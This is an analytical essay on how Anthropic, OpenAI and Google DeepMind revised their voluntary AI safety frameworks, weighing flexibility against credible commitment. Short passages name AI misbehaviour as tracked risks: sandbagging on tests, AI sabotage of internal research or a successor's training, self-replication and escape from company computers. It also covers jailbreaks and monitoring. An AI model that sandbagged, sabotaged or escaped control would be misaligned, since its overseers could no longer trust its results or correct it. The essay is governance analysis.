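# Revisable AI safety frameworks: flexibility or credible commitment

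## Safety frameworks and who may change them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks from its models. The company names the dangerous abilities it tests for, the level at which each one requires stronger protections, what those protections are, and who decides whether a model may go ahead. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These three frontier developers adopted their policies voluntarily, wrote the rules for amending them, and have amended them repeatedly.

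Most frameworks centre on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before work continues. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, explained that this form was meant to address risks that do not exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly as the technology advances. A conditional promise lets the company delay a safeguard until a model requires it, while settling in advance what the company must then do.

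In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with introducing the proposal. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Meta had one by early 2025. Anthropic had hoped other developers would follow its example, which it called a race to the top. It also wanted the policy to set a public target that would make its staff do safety work they might otherwise postpone. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from large developers.

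### One commitment from test to decision

Biological weapons are the clearest example, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI first tests how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests cover five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers examine what the model can tell a would-be attacker and what it can do with tools, such as ordering precursor materials online. They use a version that almost never refuses such requests, to estimate what a capable adversary could get out of the model. Much of the testing is automated, with a score fixed in advance that indicates a possible problem.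 If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or outside assessments. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

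Each threshold triggers its own safeguards. At High, OpenAI must have strong security controls to protect the model against theft, and it must have protections against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. It can argue that users cannot extract dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access, and it must test whichever argument it relies on. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would suffice for Critical when it wrote the document, and it must halt further development until it does. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready.

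OpenAI staff compile the test results into one report and the evidence on safeguards into another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse.

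Anthropic's policy followed the same logic with different labels. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matched to a level of capability. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, which it had designed mainly against chemical and biological misuse. It proved hard to tell when a model had reached a given level of capability. By Anthropic's account, its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. An if-then commitment therefore leaves much to the company's judgement even when its wording stays the same.

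### How a company amends its framework

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust advises on amendments but cannot veto them. On the web page where it records each version, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy "a living document" and promises to log further changes there and in the policy's changelog. It also publishes most new versions with a marked-up comparison that shows which words changed.

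OpenAI's first amendment procedure, set out in the beta version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023), let any team propose a change by submitting new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the proposal, leadership decided, and the board could overrule the decision. The April 2025 version largely keeps this procedure. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as a decision about a model. OpenAI says it will review the document at least once a year, and it too calls its framework a "living document".

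The chief executive, or a designee, can thus decide both whether a model meets the rule and whether the rule should change. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and may act without the group's participation. The board is the only check in this procedure that leadership does not control, and it has to choose to step in.

OpenAI has a different procedure for changing its second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The company's lawyers oversee updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. Material changes go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and before the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish them, with its justifications, within 30 days.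 The Preparedness Framework's amendment rule has no such deadline.

Google DeepMind described its first framework as exploratory and said it expected the document to evolve significantly. Like the other two companies, it can change its framework without the consent of any outside body.

The table lists the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by the middle of 2026, and Google DeepMind's first three.

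| Developer | Versions and dates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0: 19 September 2023<br>2.0: 15 October 2024<br>2.1: 31 March 2025<br>2.2: 14 May 2025<br>3.0: 24 February 2026<br>3.1: 2 April 2026<br>3.2: 29 April 2026<br>3.3: 26 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta: 18 December 2023<br>2: 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0: May 2024<br>2.0: February 2025<br>3.0: September 2025 |

The number of versions doesn't reliably show how much a company changed its framework. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a footnote, whereas version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite. OpenAI's short row also understates the changes under way. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, after early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety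 rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described the work as a rewrite of the company's main security document. Six weeks later, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

### The dispute

Observers disagree about these revisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 changes to its framework split experts in AI safety and security.

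On one view, companies need to revise their frameworks as they learn more. Developers wrote the first frameworks for models that did not yet exist. Anthropic described the language models of September 2023 as essentially chat interfaces, but by early 2026 models browsed the web, ran code and carried out long tasks on their own. Anthropic also concluded that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. A developer that cannot revise its first guesses will spend effort on the wrong protections or promise very little from the start.

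On the other view, a safety promise matters when it is hard to keep. A developer in a race is most tempted to drop a safeguard when it is delaying a valuable model, and the same temptation also affects the decision to amend the rule. If the company's own leaders can rewrite the promise at that moment, competitors, governments and the public have little reason to rely on it beforehand. Leaders who are free to correct a mistaken rule are also free to discard a sound one that has become burdensome, and outsiders will struggle to tell which they have done.

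### Changing, breaking, excepting and interpreting

Arguments about whether a company "went back on" its framework often confuse four kinds of conduct. The history of Anthropic's rule on evaluation timing includes two of them. The company's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late. This was a breach, though a small one, because the rule was still in force and the company did not meet it. Anthropic said that the delay had improved the quality of the tests and had posed minimal risk.

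In the new version it published the same day, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. This revision was a loosening because it permitted conduct that the earlier text forbade, whereas a tightening forbids or requires more than before. For example, a gap of five months would have broken the old rule but complies with the new one. Whether six months is the better interval is a separate question, and Anthropic's reason for the change, that rushing tests makes them worse, should be judged on its merits.

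An exception lets a company depart from its usual requirements without changing or breaching its framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains one that applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it meets several conditions, including a public acknowledgement. For example, if a rival released a model that could guide novices to a biological weapon, OpenAI could relax its misuse protections under this clause and still comply with its framework, as long as it met every condition. A critic could object to the clause itself, but that would not show that OpenAI had breached the framework.

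When a policy's wording is ambiguous, the company has to interpret it. Anthropic's first policy listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company later replaced them with tasks it considered stronger without amending the policy, though it acknowledged that the ambiguous text could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic reported this, along with the late evaluations, as an instance where it had fallen short of the full letter of its policy, so even the company did not see a sharp line between a permissive reading and a breach.

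A company can also read its rules strictly. In August 2026, the evidence on Astra was preliminary. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. On that basis, it imposed extra monitoring and its strictest security requirements without waiting for proof.

The four also differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. Outsiders can compare the texts before and after a revision, and OpenAI must announce any use of its exception. A breach may stay hidden until the company reports it, as Anthropic did, or someone with access to the facts finds it. Interpretation is even harder to check, especially where the text omits the standard the company must meet. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), thought the new version was better structured.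 But its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so he judged that the document "isn't much of a commitment". If a company must "sufficiently minimize" a risk and also decides what is sufficient, it can relax its practice considerably without amending its framework.

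## Anthropic's revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the eight revisions corrected rules that had worked badly, others released the company from rules it would soon have had to follow, and a single revision could do both. Four questions help to distinguish these two kinds of change.

A change to a company's safety policy is a retreat only if it permits something the old text forbade. It also matters whether the old clause was about to constrain the company. A company gains little by dropping a safeguard it would not need for years, but dropping one it needs next month may save a lot of money and time. New evidence about risk is a better stated reason for changing a safety rule than cost or competition. What replaced the old clause matters too, because a company that has found a better way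 to control a risk can write it into its policy.

The answers are only clues, and the one about timing can mislead. Companies often discover that a rule is badly designed when they first try to apply it, which is also when the rule first becomes a burden. The stated reasons come from the company itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision, but it omits or only briefly mentions some changes to the wording.

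### Version 2.0 and the four shortfalls

The first version set precise rules for testing. Anthropic had to run evaluations it had specified in advance and repeat them every three months. It also had to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and keep a sixfold margin in scale between current models and a dangerous capability.

The company removed most of these numbers in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It had to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, using the best tests available at the time, and its board no longer approved the tests in advance. The company had to run a full assessment after six months of improvements to a model, or sooner if the model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency) had grown fourfold.

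Anthropic relaxed several safeguards as well. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stronger protections. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts only further testing and faster preparation. The company also dropped a promise to protect models under ASL-2, the standard then in force, against attacks at scale and distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. For internal use and trusted customers, access controls and monitoring could now replace intensive adversarial testing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, add that version 2.0 widened the clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

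Other changes tightened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, began requiring written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and brought internal critics and outside experts into its assessments.

On the same day, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted four shortfalls. Besides the late evaluations and the substituted autonomy tasks, it disclosed two weaknesses in its testing. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin and had relied on observation and rough prediction instead.

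Anthropic judged that all four cases had posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps systematically. In the other three cases it changed the rule by lengthening the interval, no longer specifying tests in advance, and giving up the fixed margin. Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking compliance.

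The timing of version 2.0 counts against it, since several of these clauses were already in force and the company had just fallen short of three of them. Anthropic's reasons are more reassuring, because they are claims about testing and risk that other specialists can assess, and none concerns competition. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests, and it had found that nobody could yet predict how wide a safety margin should be. It removed the distillation promise because models under ASL-2 had not reached dangerous capabilities. But the change made the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could see that an evaluation was three days late, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

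### Version 2.1 and the promise to define the next level

In the first version, Anthropic also promised to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, it would have its tests for recognising an ASL-4 model ready by the time it had an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. The promise was close to falling due, since the company activated ASL-3 52 days later, on 22 May. Anthropic said the promise was needlessly complicated because thresholds for different dangers do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It instead committed to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a weaker duty, because the company can fulfil it by reviewing the list and changing nothing.

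The same revision did part of what the promise was meant to achieve. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate the improvement of AI systems. Anthropic had therefore described some dangers beyond ASL-3 before it reached that level. It had done much less to define the safeguards for them. Williams and Freund observe that the company never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards and later deleted the references to them.

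On its web page, Anthropic called version 2.1 a set of "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the promise it replaced. The deleted promise appears only in the changelog.

### Version 2.2, eight days before ASL-3

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It changed one footnote, about who the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under the control of a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

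Anthropic argued that neither group mattered much to the dangers that ASL-3 addressed. In its main weapons scenario, large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model in any case. In its AI research scenarios, the main danger was that an AI system would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

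Much of Anthropic's argument about risk is plausible. It is weaker on stolen weights, because a developer cannot recall them the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument also contains no new evidence, so Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered. Instead, Anthropic narrowed the standard a week before it came into use and did not replace the protection it removed. Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the old wording by 22 May. If it could not, the amendment let it avoid either a delay or a breach.

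### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" that Anthropic would not train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that sentence. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

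Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Outside these two situations, the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop when it considers a model's risks unacceptable. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to deliver the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

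Observers disagree about how much the deletion weakened Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause in a footnote already made the old policy's commitments conditional in principle, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They report that others think the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. The direction of the change is clearer. Under the old policy, strong safeguards were the default, and Anthropic could lower them in response to a careless rival. Under the new one, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

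Anthropic attributed the removal of the clause to competition, arguing that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company thus removed the clause because it expected the clause to constrain its actions.

Anthropic also moved stronger security from its commitments to its recommendations. The old policy would eventually have required the company to meet an ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic now recommends protection roughly equal to Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which means defending a model's weights against theft by states. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it promises only to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections and to pursue ambitious security research.

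Anthropic recommends that once AI can dramatically accelerate research, developers guard against malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation does not bind Anthropic, but the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff.

Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds for AI research. The lower threshold in version 2.2, AI R&D-4, covered the automation of entry-level research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed both this threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. Its single threshold is roughly at the level of the old upper one and applies to a model that could compress two years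 of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

Here the old clause was close to binding. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It said, however, that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult, and that the assessments involved more subjective judgement than it would like. For this reason, the company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. It was therefore producing much of the analysis that an affirmative case would have contained, but after 24 February it no longer had to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

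Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It added a category for sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets, such as one that could manipulate the training of its successor. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removals.

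### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic accepted two new duties in exchange for the clauses it removed. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each kind of danger, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether and why the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a high absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk given other developers' models.

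The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. An outside review is required when the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require one. Williams and Freund object that the system still relies largely on self-reporting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, after the August 2026 edition, that he had been wrong to doubt the reports, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

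The other new duty is to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic describes these as ambitious but achievable goals, not hard commitments. It may change them, though it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic intends the public goals to push it to do the work needed to meet them, as it had wanted its first policy to do.

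In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. It said it was only moderately confident that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The original wording and target date remain in a public archive, so outsiders can check whether the company moved the target. However, Anthropic itself compared the results and declared the goal met.

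New goals can also be closer to the subject of the old pause commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the Roadmap of 19 October included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic reasoned there that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.

Risk Reports and Roadmaps give outsiders more information about what Anthropic is doing than the earlier versions did. Neither requires the company to stop, so they do not serve the main function of the pause commitment.

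### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the recent changes under five headings: the AI research threshold, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, the dates that reports cover, redactions, and governance. In mid-November, Nicholas Zinner still cited the last of the four revisions, version 3.4, as the current policy.

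Anthropic had the most trouble with the AI research threshold. Readers could take the wording of version 3.0 to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities. A footnote gives an example. If AI developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, progress in a normal year is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so "double the rate" means an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because twice the input does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

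By version 3.4, a model or a trend could meet the threshold in two ways. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline was the faster of two rates: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It also had to be plausible that automated research accounted for much of the doubling, and the trend had to seem likely to accelerate further. If AI tools merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out, the threshold would not be met, however large AI's contribution.

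It is hard to say whether this loosens the policy. The old baseline was the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress later sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, the new baseline is higher and the threshold harder to reach. But because of the words "or expect", the company can declare the threshold met before the acceleration shows up in its data. Anthropic's own descriptions of version 3.1 were mixed. It said on its web page that the clarification did not significantly alter the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

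Anthropic probably did not reword the rule only to avoid triggering it, since it declared the threshold met under the new wording four months later, but the timing does invite suspicion. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the unredacted figures, just below the required doubling, and that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold under the more permissive half of the new definition, based on what it expected from future models.

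Version 3.3 raised the capability needed to cross the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons but lowered the amount of damage required. In version 3.0, the threshold covered a model that could significantly help a team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that gave partial help with an extreme weapon might therefore cross only the old threshold, while one that replaced a specialist in making a COVID-scale weapon might cross only the new one. Anthropic said that the revision tracked the threat of concern more closely.

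Several rules about Risk Reports became looser. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each draft, but Anthropic now commits only to seeking comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since version 3.4, it must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and may give the others a lightly redacted copy. It attributed this change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. A report may now describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication.

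Another change does not appear in the changelog. Version 3.0 required a report to cover any internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of the public models, for any danger in the policy. By version 3.4, the test for internal models refers only to misalignment and automated research, so a report could leave out an internal model whose additional danger was biological. This may matter little in practice, since outsiders cannot ordinarily use such a model, but someone could still steal it or misuse it from inside the company.

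Anthropic tightened other rules. It must now disclose every redaction in the public version of a report, as it had already done in its previous report. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over outside reviews. In version 3.1, the company stated that it remained free to pause in situations the policy does not cover and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this did not change what it was allowed or required to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

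### The direction of each change

The table classes the main changes as loosening, tightening or neither.

| Version | Change | Class | Where the class is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Testing interval extended from three months to six | Loosening | Little dispute about direction |
| 2.0 | Fixed tests and sixfold margin replaced by an argument that a model is far from each threshold | Loosening | Anthropic thinks fixed tests can miss new risks, so the new duty may demand more in some cases |
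| 2.0 | Autonomy threshold reduced to a checkpoint | Loosening | Little dispute about direction |
| 2.0 | Protection against distillation and attacks at scale dropped from ASL-2 | Loosening | Little dispute about direction |
| 2.0 | Clause on careless rivals widened | Loosening | Little dispute about direction |
| 2.0 | AI research threshold and written reports added | Tightening | Little dispute about direction |
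| 2.1 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes added | Tightening | Little dispute about direction |
| 2.1 | AI research threshold divided in two | Neither | Depends on the safeguards attached to the lower half |
| 2.1 | Promise to define the next level's evaluations dropped | Loosening | Anthropic offered a review of all thresholds in exchange |
| 2.2 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosening | Only the size: Anthropic called it minor |
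| 3.0 | Pause commitment removed | Loosening | Only the size: the old commitment had an escape clause |
| 3.0 | State-proof security moved to industry-wide recommendations | Loosening | Only the size, for the same reason |
| 3.0 | Lower AI research threshold and affirmative case dropped | Loosening | Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis |
| 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons removed | Loosening | Little dispute about direction |
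| 3.0 | Sabotage category added | Tightening | The company's own duty is mainly to report |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmap required | Tightening | The Roadmap's goals are not binding |
| 3.1 | Freedom to pause stated | Neither | Little dispute about direction |
| 3.1 and 3.4 | AI research threshold reworded | Neither clearly | A higher baseline makes it harder to meet, and "or expect" makes it easier |
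| By 3.4 | Separate internal reviewers no longer required | Loosening | Anthropic must still seek comprehensive feedback |
| 3.2 | Trust given powers over outside reviews | Tightening | Little dispute about direction |
| 3.3 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons reworded | Neither clearly | The model must do more, but the damage can be smaller |
| 3.4 | Fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted Risk Report | Loosening | Little dispute about direction |
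| 3.4 | Reports may describe models as of up to 30 days earlier | Loosening | Anthropic expects more thorough reports as a result |
| By 3.4 | Internal models with only added biological or chemical danger left out of required reports | Loosening | Only the size: few people can use an internal model |
| 3.4 | Every redaction disclosed | Tightening | Anthropic was already doing this |

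## OpenAI's and other developers' revisions

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had replaced its Preparedness Framework only once, with version 2 in April 2025. The new version loosened more clauses than it tightened. It changed which risks OpenAI tracks, how dangerous a model must be before the rules apply, what OpenAI must show before a release, and who checks the work.

### The risks OpenAI tracks

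OpenAI's framework sets thresholds that oblige the company to act only for the dangers it tracks. In the December 2023 beta, it tracked four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself, escape from the company's computers or do AI research unaided. In version 2, it tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

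OpenAI adopted five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework, for adding an ability to the list. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe, must not have been possible with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria but does not explain which ones it fails. In the beta, a model reached High if it could persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI now argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's own measures: rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations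 of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) made the change on persuasion the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

OpenAI's argument is strongest for slow, diffuse harms, such as a gradual rise in propaganda, which the company can observe better once a model is in use than in a test. It is weaker for models at the old Critical level, which OpenAI described in 2023 as powerful weapons for controlling states and extracting secrets. None of the substitute measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

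OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", a danger it studies without setting a threshold. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that a bomb-maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic removed the same weapons from its policy ten months later.

OpenAI also split its model autonomy category. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list but made self-replication a research category, because it thought its account of how replication would cause harm was still immature. Under the beta, a model that could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction was rated Critical, and OpenAI could not develop it further until safeguards had reduced the risk. OpenAI now suggests responding to such a model by moving replication back to the tracked list,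 where it would still need a threshold.

Other research categories cover dangers that the beta did not list separately. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it can. OpenAI suggests either finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a high estimate of the model's real ability.

### Thresholds and the release rule

The beta had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. In biology, Medium meant that the model helped existing experts make a known weapon. If a model could teach someone with one introductory biology course to make such a weapon, OpenAI had to add safeguards that lowered the score to Medium before releasing it.

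To get the second score, OpenAI ran the same tests on the safeguarded model. In version 2, it rightly called this approach "flawed", since a model trained to refuse will fail a weapons test even if a persistent user could get round the refusals. OpenAI now measures the model's abilities with almost no refusals and assesses each safeguard separately, for example by having experts attack it or by timing how quickly staff patch a known jailbreak. This is a better test of whether safeguards work. But the new standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, lacks a written definition like the one Medium had.

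OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no part in its operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that one could call them non-functional but thought they had helped people compare models on a scale from no danger to Critical. Without them, outsiders learn that a model is below High but not how far below.

Several thresholds also changed, not all in the same direction. In cybersecurity, a model used to be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Under version 2, it is enough if the model can do this in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The new wording mattered on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had rated a model Critical for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.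 Under the old wording, OpenAI could have argued that this fell short of "all software projects". Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, and Astra might have met that test anyway.

OpenAI raised the biology thresholds. A model that could help anyone at all make a known weapon used to be rated Critical. Under version 2 the same ability is rated High, so OpenAI can continue development and release the model with safeguards. Helping an expert create a new weapon used to be rated High. It is now rated Critical if the weapon is highly dangerous, and otherwise meets neither threshold.

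OpenAI also raised the Critical threshold for AI research. The beta gave the example of a model finding and confirming, without human help, a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is making the improvement from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

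A High rating in self-improvement also has weaker consequences than it once did. Under the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High score in any category after safeguards blocked release. In version 2, High capability in self-improvement triggers only security controls, as Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

### Tests and outside checks

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of material, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. OpenAI therefore promised in the beta to test versions of each model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In version 2, testers match their methods to the access an attacker is likely to have, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". If people can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers, the company can rely on testing a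 version that rarely refuses, combined with the best available tools.

There is a case for testing models without fine-tuning, because someone who cannot retrain a model gains nothing from abilities that only retraining would bring out. But someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, so these tests may understate the abilities the thief has acquired.

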